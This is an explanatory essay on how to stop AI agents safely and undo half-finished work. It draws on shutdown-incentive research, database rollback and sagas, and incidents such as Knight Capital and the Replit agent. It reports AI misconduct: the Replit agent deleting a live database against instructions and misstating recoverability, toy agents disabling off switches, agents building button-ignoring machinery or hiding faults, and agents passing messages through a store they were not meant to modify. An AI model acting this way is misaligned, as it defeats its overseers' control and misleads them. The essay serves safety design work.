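Some agents might delay stopping because they weigh the request against unfinished work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows why adding a fixed reward, γ, to the agent's score for complying doesn't reliably prevent this. Even if γ exceeds the value of any one task, it may be less than the combined value of many tasks. Making γ infinite doesn't work either, because every option that earned it would have the same infinite score, and the agent could no longer tell good work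 from bad. The proposed solution gives each option separate scores for compliance and for the task. The agent compares compliance first and uses the task score only to choose between options with equal compliance scores.

Such an agent would stop, but among the options that count as stopping, it would choose the one with the highest task score. If moving the remaining 600 records and then switching off counts as stopping, the payroll agent will move them. The paper considers "shut down when told" a relatively clear instruction, and it relies on arrangements around the agent to reach a safe state, such as a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. The autopilot is an unusually easy case because the pilot is already at the controls.

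### Limits on a wind-down

The most familiar limit is a deadline, with a forced stop if the agent misses it. On Unix-like systems, an operator first sends a program a signal called SIGTERM, which the program can ignore or use as a cue to save its work and close its connections. If the program is still running at the deadline, the operator sends SIGKILL, which forces it to stop. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, automates this sequence. It allows 30 seconds between the two signals by default, though operators can change this. Any clean-up step they schedule before SIGTERM uses up part of the same time.

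Thirty seconds is usually enough for a web server to finish the requests it is handling, but the payroll agent might need longer. If it does, the forced stop can leave its work half done, so the order of its steps matters. The agent should cancel the new system's pay run before it unlocks the old system. If it is stopped between those two steps, nobody gets paid until the staff unlock the old system, but nobody gets paid twice. If it unlocks the old system first, a forced stop between the steps leaves both systems able to pay the same 400 people.

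A longer deadline gives a faulty agent more time to do harm, and software can do a lot of harm even in 30 seconds. One of Perez's scenarios is an agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. An agent may also ask for more time, sometimes with good reason, but the deadline has no effect if the harness grants every request.

The harness can also restrict what the agent does after the request. For the payroll agent, it might accept only commands to cancel the new pay run, discard the record in hand, unlock the old system and write a note for the staff. The agent could then not change anyone's bank details or start a subagent. But somebody has to list the allowed commands beforehand, and the list will leave out whatever they failed to foresee. If a damaged file prevents the old system from unlocking, the agent can't repair the file and has to leave it to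 the staff.

A permitted action can still be wrong in some situations. Cruise's software was supposed to pull over after some collisions, so a list of permitted actions would not have prevented the dragging. Each action on the list may need its own conditions. For example, before the agent unlocks the old system, it might have to check that the new one has not started paying people. Each condition takes time to check, and a faulty check can block a step the agent needs to take.

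A resource budget is easier to set up, because nobody has to predict the individual steps. The principal might allow ten more actions, no new spending and a fixed amount of computing time. This would rule out most of the elaborate precautions that worry Conitzer, since preparing the world for a shutdown takes many actions. A budget is less useful against a single harmful action, such as starting a pay run with the wrong bank details, which uses only one of the ten. A tight budget can also run out halfway through the wind-down if the agent has to retry a failed step, and the agent may skip checks to save actions.

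The remaining option is to have a separate system carry out the wind-down or approve each of the agent's steps in advance. If the separate system carries out the wind-down, the principal can halt the agent at once and still reach a safe state. Safety instrumented systems in chemical plants work this way. The fault monitor that finally stopped the Cruise car did too, and it did not depend on the software's incorrect estimate of where the woman was.

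A second system costs money to build and maintain, and it needs enough access to do its job. For payroll, that means another account with power over both systems, which an intruder could try to take over. Perez describes an attack of this kind on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In 2017 investigators found malware there, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

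A checker is cheaper than a second system that does all the work, but it slows down each step and is of little use if it relies on the same information as the agent. A checker that used the Cruise software's tracking data would also have placed the woman beside the car. If the payroll agent reports that it has cancelled the pay run, the checker should look in the new system to see whether it has. The checker should also use its own login and run on another machine, so that whatever disables the agent doesn't also disable the checker.

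These limits benefit a principal deciding whether to allow a wind-down mainly by reducing the harm a faulty agent could do. When the payroll staff were ready to take over and the agent could use all its permissions, halting at once was better if the chance of a fault was above 1%.

Suppose the stop command itself blocks the new pay run, so the agent can only discard the record in hand, unlock the old system and write a note. The worst it could do might be to claim in the note that the new system had already paid the first 400 people. If the staff believed this and paid only the other 600, 400 wages would be late, a harm of 40 at the earlier figure of 0.1 per late wage. Halting at once still has an expected harm of 10, so the threshold would rise from 1% to 25%. A head of payroll with only a vague suspicion could then let the agent unlock the old system, but should check with the bank that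 the 400 people were paid before relying on the note.

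## Undoing work already started

Once the payroll agent has cancelled the new system's pay run and unlocked the old system, the staff can pay everyone on time, but the new system still holds 400 copied records. If the firm has dropped the move for good, it will want those copies deleted and the agent's other changes reversed. How much can be undone depends on what the agent recorded as it worked and whether its actions had effects outside the firm's systems.

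### How a database rolls back

Databases group changes into transactions, each of which takes effect either completely or not at all. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) explains how this works and where the method fails. Jim Gray was then a computer scientist at Tandem, which made computers for banks and other businesses that could not tolerate failures.

Suppose a customer moves €100 from an account holding €500 to one holding €200. The database goes through three steps:

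1. It writes a log entry with the name of the transaction, the paying account, the old balance (€500) and the new one (€400), and changes the balance.
2. It does the same for the receiving account, with €200 as the old balance and €300 as the new one.
3. It writes a commit record, which makes both changes permanent.

If the customer cancels or the computer fails before the commit record, the database reads the transaction's log entries from last to first and restores the old balances. After a crash, it does this for every transaction without a commit record. Another crash may interrupt this process, so repeating an undo step must do no harm. Gray solves this by numbering the versions of each item, so that the database can skip any change it has already reversed.

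The log has to survive whatever interrupted the work. Gray jokes that Hansel and Gretel's trail of breadcrumbs was "the first undo and redo log", and that it failed when a bird ate it. Similarly, if an agent keeps the only record of its actions in its own session, killing the session destroys the record.

Rollback is also difficult if someone has already used the unfinished changes. Colombo and Pace's *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* gives the example of a €100 transfer into an account, followed by a €90 transfer out. If the €100 transfer fails, the account may not hold enough for the €90 one, which would then fail too. Databases therefore hide a transaction's changes until it commits, often by locking the data.

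Some actions can't be undone by restoring an old value. Gray calls these real actions, and his examples include operating a cash dispenser and moving the wings of an aircraft. The system can and must undo protected actions, such as ordinary database changes. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need undoing.

Gray's rule is to hold real actions back until the transaction commits. A cash machine that follows it releases the notes only after the withdrawal has committed. If the customer cancels before that, the database restores the balance and no cash has left the machine. The payroll agent could likewise have waited to email employees until it had moved all 1,000 records. A cancellation at record 400 would then have left no emails to correct.

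### When two systems have to agree

A single log isn't enough when a change involves two separate databases. Suppose the payroll agent also has to mark each employee's record in the old system as transferred, so that the old system won't pay that employee. If only the new system saves its half of the change, both systems will pay the employee, and if only the old system saves its half, neither system will.

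Two-phase commit prevents one database from committing its part of a transaction while another aborts. A coordinating program first sends each database a request to prepare to commit. Before replying yes, a database must save enough information to either finish or undo its part. If every reply is yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and sends it to all the databases. If any reply is no, they all abort.

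A database can withdraw on its own until it answers yes. After that, the coordinator may already have told the other database to commit. If the new payroll system withdrew at that point, the old system would have marked the employee as transferred, and nobody would pay her. The new system can't commit on its own either, since the old one may have answered no, so it has to keep the record locked and wait for the coordinator's decision. According to Gray, the protocol is meant to keep this wait as short as possible.

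This is a problem if the agent is the coordinator and someone kills it between the answers and the decision. Both systems then hold a locked record and have no instruction to commit or abort. An operator who tells one of them to abort may leave the change made in one system but not the other. The operator should first check the coordinator's log. If the log contains no decision to commit, both systems can safely abort, provided the coordinator cannot come back and decide otherwise. It is safer to use ordinary software as the coordinator, if that software keeps running when the agent stops.

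Finishing a commit already under way normally takes a fraction of a second, so it barely delays a stop. But the commit covers only one record. An agent that tried to make the whole move in a single commit would have to keep 1,000 records locked until the end.

### Long tasks and compensating steps

Gray's typical transaction lasted a second or two. Longer transactions hold their locks longer, and other work has to wait. Two transactions can also deadlock, each waiting forever for the other's locks, as Java's threads sometimes did. Gray reports that the deadlock rate appears to rise with the fourth power of transaction size. If so, making transactions ten times as large would produce about 10,000 times as many deadlocks.

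Some long tasks also involve several companies. In another of Gray's examples, a travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels. Each booking is already a finished transaction at another company, and the travel agent can't restore that company's database to its earlier state. The agent can only cancel each booking with a new transaction.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed a general way to organise such tasks. A saga is a long task split into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ. Each commits separately, and other people's transactions can run in between. Each step has a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ. If someone cancels after step k, the usual sequence is

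T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

The system can save each compensating step, with the details it needs, when the original step finishes. Gray suggests that if nothing else works, the compensating step might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

Colombo and Pace describe a bookshop that reduces its stock count, then packs an order while charging the customer, and then books a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop refunds the customer and unpacks the books. It increases the stock count and emails the customer only after both steps are done. If the unpacking fails, the books are not back on the shelf, so the stock count should not rise. Unlike a rollback, the refund leaves a trace, because the customer's account shows two payments and perhaps a fee.

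The payroll move can be written as a saga with six kinds of step. The copying and emailing repeat for each employee.

| Step | Compensating step | Can the agent compensate for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the old system | Unlock it | Yes, but staff must re-enter changes that the lock blocked |
| Schedule the new system's pay run | Cancel it | Yes, until the run starts |
| Copy a record to the new system | Delete the copy | Yes, after saving any changes made to it since |
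| Email the employee about new payslips | Send a correction | Only partly |
| Pay wages from the new system | Ask for the money back | No, because the bank or the employee may refuse |
| Erase the original records | None | No, unless someone kept a backup |

Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* uses the term "pivot transaction" for the point after which a system can no longer go back. The system then has to complete the remaining steps, retrying them if necessary. Here the pivot is the pay run. Once the new system has paid 400 people, the sensible course is to mark them as paid and get wages to the other 600, even if the firm regrets starting the move.

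If the head of payroll cancels earlier, at record 400, undoing the steps in strict reverse order is risky, because the agent would send 400 corrections and delete 400 copies before it cancelled the pay run. If that took more than six hours, the new system would start paying whoever was left in it. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* allows the agent to undo changes to the most sensitive data first. The agent should complete its wind-down first, so that wages can still go out on time if a deadline interrupts the rest. It can then carry over any bank details that employees have changed, delete the copies and send the corrections.

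Compensation can also fail partway. Microsoft recommends recording its progress, making each step safe to repeat, and alerting a person when retries don't work. Some steps, such as deleting a copy, are already safe to repeat, but retrying a refund could send the same payment back twice.

The principal may also not want everything undone. In Microsoft's version of the travel example, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering another hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and the customer should make that choice. The head of payroll might likewise prefer to keep 400 checked records in the new system until next month.

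### Which state to restore

The three obvious baselines for undoing work are the world before the task, the world at the moment of the stop request, and the world as it would have been without the agent.

One employee changed her bank account in the new system after her record moved. Suppose the agent has also corrected ten wrong tax codes in both systems. Restoring the state before the task would erase her change and bring back the ten errors. Restoring the state at the moment of the request would keep her change and the corrections, but also the lock and the scheduled pay run. The third baseline, the state that would exist without the agent, preserves her change, because she would probably have made it in the old system. But the tax codes would still be wrong, so the agent would have to put the errors back.

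Researchers have met the same problem in work on impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave simulated agents the score

r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the size of the penalty. They compared several baselines and several versions of d in small grid worlds.

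One version of d is relative reachability. For each possible state x, let R(s; x) measure how easily the agent can reach x from s. Then

d(s; s′) = average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The penalty grows as the agent loses access to states it could have reached from the baseline. Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues also tested attainable utility, a measure that Turner and colleagues developed. It considers a set of other goals the agent might have had and averages the change in how well the agent could achieve them. If V_r(s) is the best score available from s on goal r, the measure is

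d(s; s′) = average over r of |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|.

In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, both measures led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. The agent cannot bring the sushi back once someone eats it, so it avoided the penalty by preventing the meal. An agent that restored payroll to its starting state would similarly undo an employee's legitimate change of bank account.

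Using a baseline in which the agent had done nothing solved the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it caused another problem in a world where a vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earned a reward for taking the vase off, and under several versions of the penalty it then put the vase back, just as the payroll agent puts back the wrong tax codes. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline.

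Some versions of relative reachability avoided this because they penalised only irreversible losses, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible. Krakovna and colleagues also tried a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. It avoided both the sushi problem and the vase problem, because the agent was penalised once for each effect and had no continuing penalty to reduce by undoing the effect.

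The stepwise baseline has a serious gap as a guide to undoing. Flo, summarising this research for the *Alignment Newsletter*, points out that it gives an agent no incentive to offset unwanted delayed effects once they are in motion. A pay run that the agent scheduled an hour ago would already be part of the baseline, so the agent would have no incentive to cancel it. Krakovna and colleagues give another example of a bad default. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

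The choice of baseline can also affect whether an agent lets itself be stopped. In a further test, the agent could disable an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the do-nothing baseline, the agent disabled the switch under versions of both measures that penalised only losses, but not under versions that also penalised gains. With the starting-state baseline, it left the switch on under every version.

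These agents were avoiding penalties during a task in a toy world, and none had received an order to undo its work. But an agent with that order would have an even more direct reason to restore a bad baseline. No single past or imagined state seems right to restore for payroll. A better instruction is to remove the agent's own changes, keep what other people have done since, and ask the principal about any useful side effects.

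Gray's paper describes part of the method for this. Suppose an employee has 10 days of leave, the agent adds 5 carried over from last year, and her manager then books 3, leaving 12. Restoring the old value gives 10 and loses the manager's booking. Subtracting the agent's 5 days gives 7, which is correct. This works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Subtraction can't undo a change to a bank account number, but the agent can check whether the current number is still the one it wrote. If not, someone else has changed it, and the agent should leave that change alone or carry it over.

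### Knight Capital's failed fix

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, tried to fix a fault by going back to earlier software, according to the US securities regulator's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013).

Knight had installed new code on the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker on incoming orders that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and didn't retest the function. When marked orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

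Knight's staff tried to find the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so Power Peg began running on those servers too. The old software had been harmless the day before only because no orders with the marker were arriving. Rolling back one part of a system can be dangerous if other parts have since changed.

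In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other stocks, and would have to buy them back. Restoring a database could not erase either position, because the other parties to the trades had bought and sold real shares.

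Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their combined size. Its own trading probably made the loss worse, since in 37 of the stocks prices moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, which is a strong argument for disconnecting first and diagnosing later. The SEC found that Knight lacked clear guidance for its technical staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

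### Replit's deleted database

Knight's staff undid the wrong thing, whereas in July 2025 a coding agent wrongly told its user that a deletion could not be undone. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports Lemkin's account that the agent deleted a production database (the live one, not a copy for testing) although he had told it not to change any code without permission.

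In posts from 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him its rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of this database. He then reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) gives a slightly different account, saying that Lemkin recovered the data manually. It reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

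The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that lists database changes among the things the feature restores. The description also refers to the user's "entire development environment", which might leave it unclear whether live data is covered. Either way, the agent gave a definite answer that turned out to be wrong.

A user who believes such an answer may stop looking for a backup, or start rebuilding and overwrite data that was still recoverable. The opposite mistake is just as dangerous, because a user may approve a deletion that the agent wrongly says is reversible. The principal should check the storage system directly, and ideally test a restore before the agent starts work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune reports that the company responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving rollback and developing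 a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Undo systems for language-model agents

Most research on long-running agents still does not include a way to undo work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it examined (about 6%).

Rollback is easiest inside a sandbox, where the harness can save the agent's files and running programs and restore them later. The agent usually has to wait during each save. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a faster design, measured 840 milliseconds per save for one existing system and 1,072 for another. Saving after each of 1,000 payroll records would therefore add 14 to 18 minutes. Saving only the files takes fewer resources, but restoring a state then requires restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions. Restoring a state this way took 14.2 seconds, about half of it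 spent repeating actions.

Repeating actions is dangerous if some of them affect the outside world. *Atomix* (2026) introduced faults to compare its transaction system with one that restores a checkpoint and replays actions. On website tasks with a 10% fault rate, Atomix finished cleanly 73% of the time and the replay system 68%. On desktop tasks, the figures were 63% and 62%. But in a stress test with a 30% fault rate and an irreversible confirmation, Atomix finished cleanly in 65% of runs, while the replay system, which sent the confirmation again, did so in only 25%.

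*Cordon* (Chen, 2026) applies Gray's rule about real actions to agents. The system keeps changes to local data reversible and holds back external effects, such as messages, until it has checked the whole sequence of actions. Chen reports fewer irreversible failures, with modest delays and requests for approval. Any such system is limited because some tasks need an answer from outside before they can continue. For example, a travel agent can't find out which hotels have rooms if it holds back every booking request.

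*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to teams of language-model agents to deal with effects that have already left the system. It saves each step's inputs, outputs and context so that a compensating step can run even if the original agent is no longer available, and it tracks dependencies between steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to choose the compensating tool and the details to pass to it, because the model may get these wrong, for example by sending a payroll correction to the wrong 400 people.

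An alternative is to plan how to reverse an action before taking it. *POLAR* (2026) uses a formal description of the tools and data to search for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed one, and it blocks the proposed action if its reversibility score is too low. POLAR contrasts this with STRATUS, an earlier system whose undo agent keeps a list of the actions it may have to reverse. The list is useful after a failure, but it doesn't let anyone inspect the recovery plan beforehand.

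Planning how to undo an action requires information that tools often don't provide. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) examines the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A tool can be labeled as only reading data or as possibly destroying something, but these labels don't directly specify which action would reverse the tool's effects, who may take that action, what it would cost, or how long the old data will remain available.

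*NaSh* (2025) proposes that services return such information with every response, including a deadline for undoing. If one service calls others, it would pass on the earliest deadline. For example, if a bank lets the firm recall wages until 4 pm and the payroll system keeps deleted records for 30 days, the agent should treat 4 pm as the deadline for undoing the whole operation. *NaSh* also points out that a service might undo an action but keep the payment for it.

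Even with good tools, an agent may not know whether the step it needs to undo happened. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios, tests agents on faults before, during and after a change. When the fault comes after the change, the agent has not received confirmation that the remote system made it. If the agent tries again, it may charge a customer twice. A stop request can also arrive at this point, and an agent that assumed the charge had failed would leave it in place. The agent needs to check the account before deciding whether to issue a refund.

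Current agents also seem much better trained to carry out tasks than to undo them. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested whether agents that operate computers through the screen could restore earlier states. The strongest agents tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-CUA, had limited success, and the strongest open-source agent, EvoCUA-32B, recovered less than 1% of the time on average. The paper suggests that training agents almost entirely on completing tasks may weaken their ability to reverse them. More capable models were available when the paper appeared, so these results may understate what the best agents can now do.

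Saving the old state is safer than asking a model to reconstruct it. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested this on changes to an agent's own instructions. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original behaviour. Having a model write an undo without seeing the old instructions did not. The three reconstructed versions passed between 52% and 57% of the training tasks, compared with 62% for the original. The difference was not statistically significant, and the three versions were very similar to each other, so this is weak evidence about reconstruction in general. Restoring the saved copy also could not undo the answers the changed agent had already given to users.

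Compensation is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design that requires the most from existing systems. If two agents have changed the same records in turn, undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the other.

If the principal revokes the payroll agent's passwords as part of a stop request, the agent can no longer delete the copied records or cancel the pay run. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes that permission to take an action should include permission to compensate for it if the conditions that justified it no longer hold. But leaving that permission with the agent would defeat the purpose of revoking its access, particularly if an intruder controls the agent. *Always-On Agents*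 found no work that tested whether a system could roll back an agent's external effects after the agent's authority had lapsed. If the firm has a separate system for winding down the agent's work, that system could also run the compensating steps, but only after the agent has lost access.

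## Preparing for a stop before it comes

If a firm stops its payroll agent at record 400 while it is copying records to a new system, most of the cleanup comes from choices the agent made before it copied the first record. It locked the old system indefinitely and scheduled a pay run that needs no approval, so someone has to unlock the system and cancel the run. The agent could instead have set a lock that expires after ten minutes unless renewed, and a pay run that goes ahead only if a member of staff confirms it. If the harness then halted the agent, the lock would expire, the new system would pay nobody, and staff could pay all 1,000 people the usual way.

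These choices have drawbacks. If the agent is merely slow, the lock may expire while it is still copying, and someone may change a record it has already copied. If the confirmation is forgotten, nobody gets paid, even after a successful move. But these choices make an immediate halt much less risky. With a permanent lock that nobody opened in time, halting the payroll agent at once was worthwhile only if the chance of a fault was above 10%. With an expiring lock that fails in one stop out of 100, the same calculation lowers that threshold to 0.1%.

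### Abortable plans

*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes plans that an AI can easily abort, leaving very little net effect on the world. In its example, someone tells an AI to paint a car pink, and the AI starts by building microscopic, self-copying machines to do the painting. A shutdown button makes the AI switch off or save its state to disk, but the machines it has already built may keep going. An AI with an abort button would have designed the machines so that, with very little further action from the AI, they and all their copies would quietly self-destruct.

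The recall mechanism has to be built into the first machine. If the number of machines doubles every hour, one becomes about a million in 20 hours. An AI that then started disabling 10,000 an hour would fall further behind every hour. If each machine builds a recall receiver into every copy it makes, recalling a million takes hardly more effort than recalling ten. The copying also has to be very reliable. If one copy in 100,000 lacked a working receiver, these errors would have produced about ten such machines by hour 20, and neither they nor their copies would respond to the recall.

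The idea can be written as a condition on the whole plan. Let Pₜ be the first t steps and Aₜ the abort procedure from that point. The plan is abortable if, for some small limit k,

impact(Pₜ followed by Aₜ) ≤ k for every t.

A saga also pairs each step with a compensating step, but it puts no limit on what remains after compensation. An agent making an abortable plan would have to avoid steps with no good compensation or leave them until last. For payroll, those steps are sending the emails and paying the wages.

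Few useful tasks can meet the condition from start to finish, because their purpose is to have a lasting effect. Stopping halfway through the painting leaves the car half pink unless the machines can also remove paint. Someone also has to choose how to measure impact and against which baseline, which raises the same difficulties as undoing work.

*Shutdown utility function*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, treats aborting as a harder problem than shutting down and recommends working on shutdown first. Shutdown is still hard, because an AI that wanted only to stay off might build another system that used all the matter in the universe to prevent anyone from restarting it. An AI that valued every outcome equally might also do something harmful, because nothing would determine what it did.

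### Fallbacks for half-finished work

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, applies a similar idea to office work. In its example, someone stops an agent that is scheduling a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations. The paper suggests that agents could always prepare a fallback procedure in advance. This agent could launch a script beforehand that would tell the two invitees that the agent had stopped and the meeting might not happen. The script would also help if the agent crashed, for example because of an internet outage.

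The agent should update the script before it sends each invitation. Otherwise, a stop between the two steps leaves someone expecting a meeting that nobody is arranging. With the script updated first, the worst result is that someone gets an apology for an invitation they never received.

A script can handle only the situations its writer foresaw. Shavit and colleagues expect fallbacks to become harder to maintain as agents' tasks grow more complex, and acknowledge that a graceful fallback may itself need an agent, perhaps a separate one. For example, a fixed script may be unable to identify which of 400 payroll records an unusual fault has damaged. A second agent might be able to, but if it runs on the same model it may make the same mistake as the first, and someone must be able to stop it too. It should probably have a narrower job than the first agent and a deadline after which a person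 takes over.

People can't always take over, though. Shavit and colleagues describe a company whose loan-approval chatbots normally fail 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle the failures. If every chatbot fails at once, the staff face 100 times as many cases. Waymo's remote workers had a similar problem when the San Francisco power cut led many cars to send requests for help at the same time.

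The white paper leaves open whether users should have to refuse any action that has no fallback. Such a rule seems sensible for a pay run, but if it applied to each of 1,000 copied records, staff would probably approve requests without reading them.

### Stopping everything the agent has started

Shavit and colleagues also say that the original user should be able to gracefully stop every subagent an agent starts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which considers the risks from many agents working together, points out that this requires reliably tracking all the work the agents have started or delegated. It also recommends a safe way to resume in case the stop was a mistake.

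An agent has to register each subagent before starting it, or a stop that arrives between the two steps will miss the subagent. The harness should also block new launches before it reads the list of running subagents. Otherwise, the agent could start another one after the harness has read the list.

*Safe AI Evaluation* describes a shutdown controller that uses records of this kind to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The agents cannot change the records. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work too, and it can't stop anything that has left the evaluator's control.

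A record of which agent started which can still omit connections between the agents. Perez cites OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which a group of agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not modify. Stopping one agent would not have removed the messages it had left there for the others, so an operator would also have needed to close that channel.

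Developers have already built some of the software that this kind of stop needs. Conductor, a system for running multi-step workflows, can stop a long-running agent when someone ends the workflow that started it. The Agent Client Protocol gives an example of a cancellation spreading from one request to others. Strands Agents' *v1.0.0-rc.3* (2026), a release of a toolkit for building agents, checks for a cancellation while the model is producing output and before each tool runs. But it never interrupts a running tool, which continues to the end unless its own code checks for the cancellation.

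A stop that doesn't reach an agent's tools can look complete while they are still running. In *fix(executor): propagate Stop All signal to in-flight tool subprocesses*, a proposed software fix, core-be reports a May 2026 test of one company's "Stop All" button. An agent was running a command that waited ten minutes and then printed a message. When the chief technology officer pressed the button, the task disappeared from the display, but the command kept running and blocked the agent's inbox for about ten minutes, because the button had closed the connection to the model without ending the command. The task would have disappeared from the display in the same way if the command had been copying payroll records.

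*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test that stops an agent at six different moments, including while a tool is running and while the agent is waiting for approval. One stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause. Among the faults the paper lists, clicking "Allow" on an old approval request can trigger a step after the agent has been stopped. The harness can also crash after stopping correctly and skip its clean-up, including any fallback that depends on the harness. A script already running as a separate program, as Shavit and colleagues propose, would survive that crash.

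### Why an obedient agent may not prepare

Being willing to stop doesn't give an agent a reason to spend effort on these preparations. Soares and colleagues show this with utility indifference, a method meant to remove an agent's reasons to resist a shutdown button by compensating it for whatever it would lose.

Let v_N(a) be the task score the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button, and v_S(a) the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. After a press, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a compensation of

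f(a) = v_N(a) − v_S(a).

Either way, the agent expects v_N(a) in total, so it will not sacrifice any task value to prevent a press. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can no longer change the compensation, so it does best by shutting down as well as it still can.

Unfortunately, the compensation also covers damage the agent has done to its own ability to stop. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent is starting a construction project and writing the software that will control the heavy machinery. It could make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the button. Suppose this takes a little extra time and lowers the task score from 100 to 99.9, while machinery that ignores the button lowers the shutdown score from 0 to −1,000.

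| Machinery | Task score if nobody presses | Shutdown score after a press | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts safely | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent builds machinery that doesn't respond to the button, because that scores 0.1 more in both cases. When someone presses the button, the agent will do its best to shut down, but the cranes will keep moving. According to Theorem 6 of the paper, if one action is better for the task by ε > 0 and worse for shutdown by δ > 0, the agent takes it, however small ε is and however large δ is.

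Telling the agent to stay stoppable "at all costs" would also be a mistake. Soares and colleagues warn in a footnote that such an agent would use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could shut down. They leave open how much it should devote to these checks.

One answer is to weigh the two losses by the probability of a stop, q. Preparing is then worthwhile if

q × δ > (1 − q) × ε.

In the construction example, this holds if q is above about 0.01%, so the agent should almost always write the safer software. But an agent that used its own estimate of q could also raise its score by making a stop less likely, perhaps by hiding a fault from its principal.

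Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids this by fixing the weights in advance. The agent adds two expected scores, its task score if someone sets the instruction to "continue" and its shutdown score if someone sets it to "stop". It ignores any influence it has over which instruction it gets. Machinery that halts scores 99.9 + 0, and machinery that ignores the button scores 100 − 1,000, so the agent builds the first kind. Carey and Everitt find that such an agent prepares for a stop and avoids creating subagents that nobody can stop. It still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

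*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) says its agents meet all five requirements in *Corrigibility*, including the requirement that subagents obey shutdown commands. Critics reply that before the shutdown button is pressed, the agent acts as if it will pursue its task indefinitely, so it should prefer to build a successor that ignores the button. Defenders point to the paper's simulation, in which the agent doesn't build such a successor. The paper itself describes a case in which an agent meets every requirement but is still less correctable than its designers would like.

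### Giving shutdown a veto

In Wentworth and Lorell's design, a part of the agent that values shutdown must agree to each action. Another part values the task. If either part objects, the agent takes a default action. With u₁ as the task score and u₂ as the shutdown score, the parts maximise

E[u₁ | do(button unpressed)] and E[u₂ | do(button pressed)].

The "do" means that each part treats the button's state as settled from outside, so neither has a reason to try to influence it. Each part is also certain that the button will end up the way it expects, so they agree to a bet in which the task part takes control if the button stays unpressed and the shutdown part takes control if someone presses it.

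Suppose the default in the construction example is to build nothing, which has a shutdown score of 0. The shutdown part then vetoes machinery that would score −1,000. For the same reason, it would normally veto a subagent that pursued only the task. Utility indifference failed to produce this preparation.

Wentworth and Lorell argue for the design informally, in a toy problem with one chance to press the button. They assume that designers can supply both scores, that both parts reason very well and can make binding agreements, and that the default isn't the best outcome for either part.

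That last assumption is hard to meet. If the default is to do nothing, the shutdown part may be able to get a perfect shutdown by vetoing everything. It gains nothing by agreeing to machinery that halts safely, because that scores 0 on shutdown, no better than building nothing. Designers would have to give it an incentive to let work begin.

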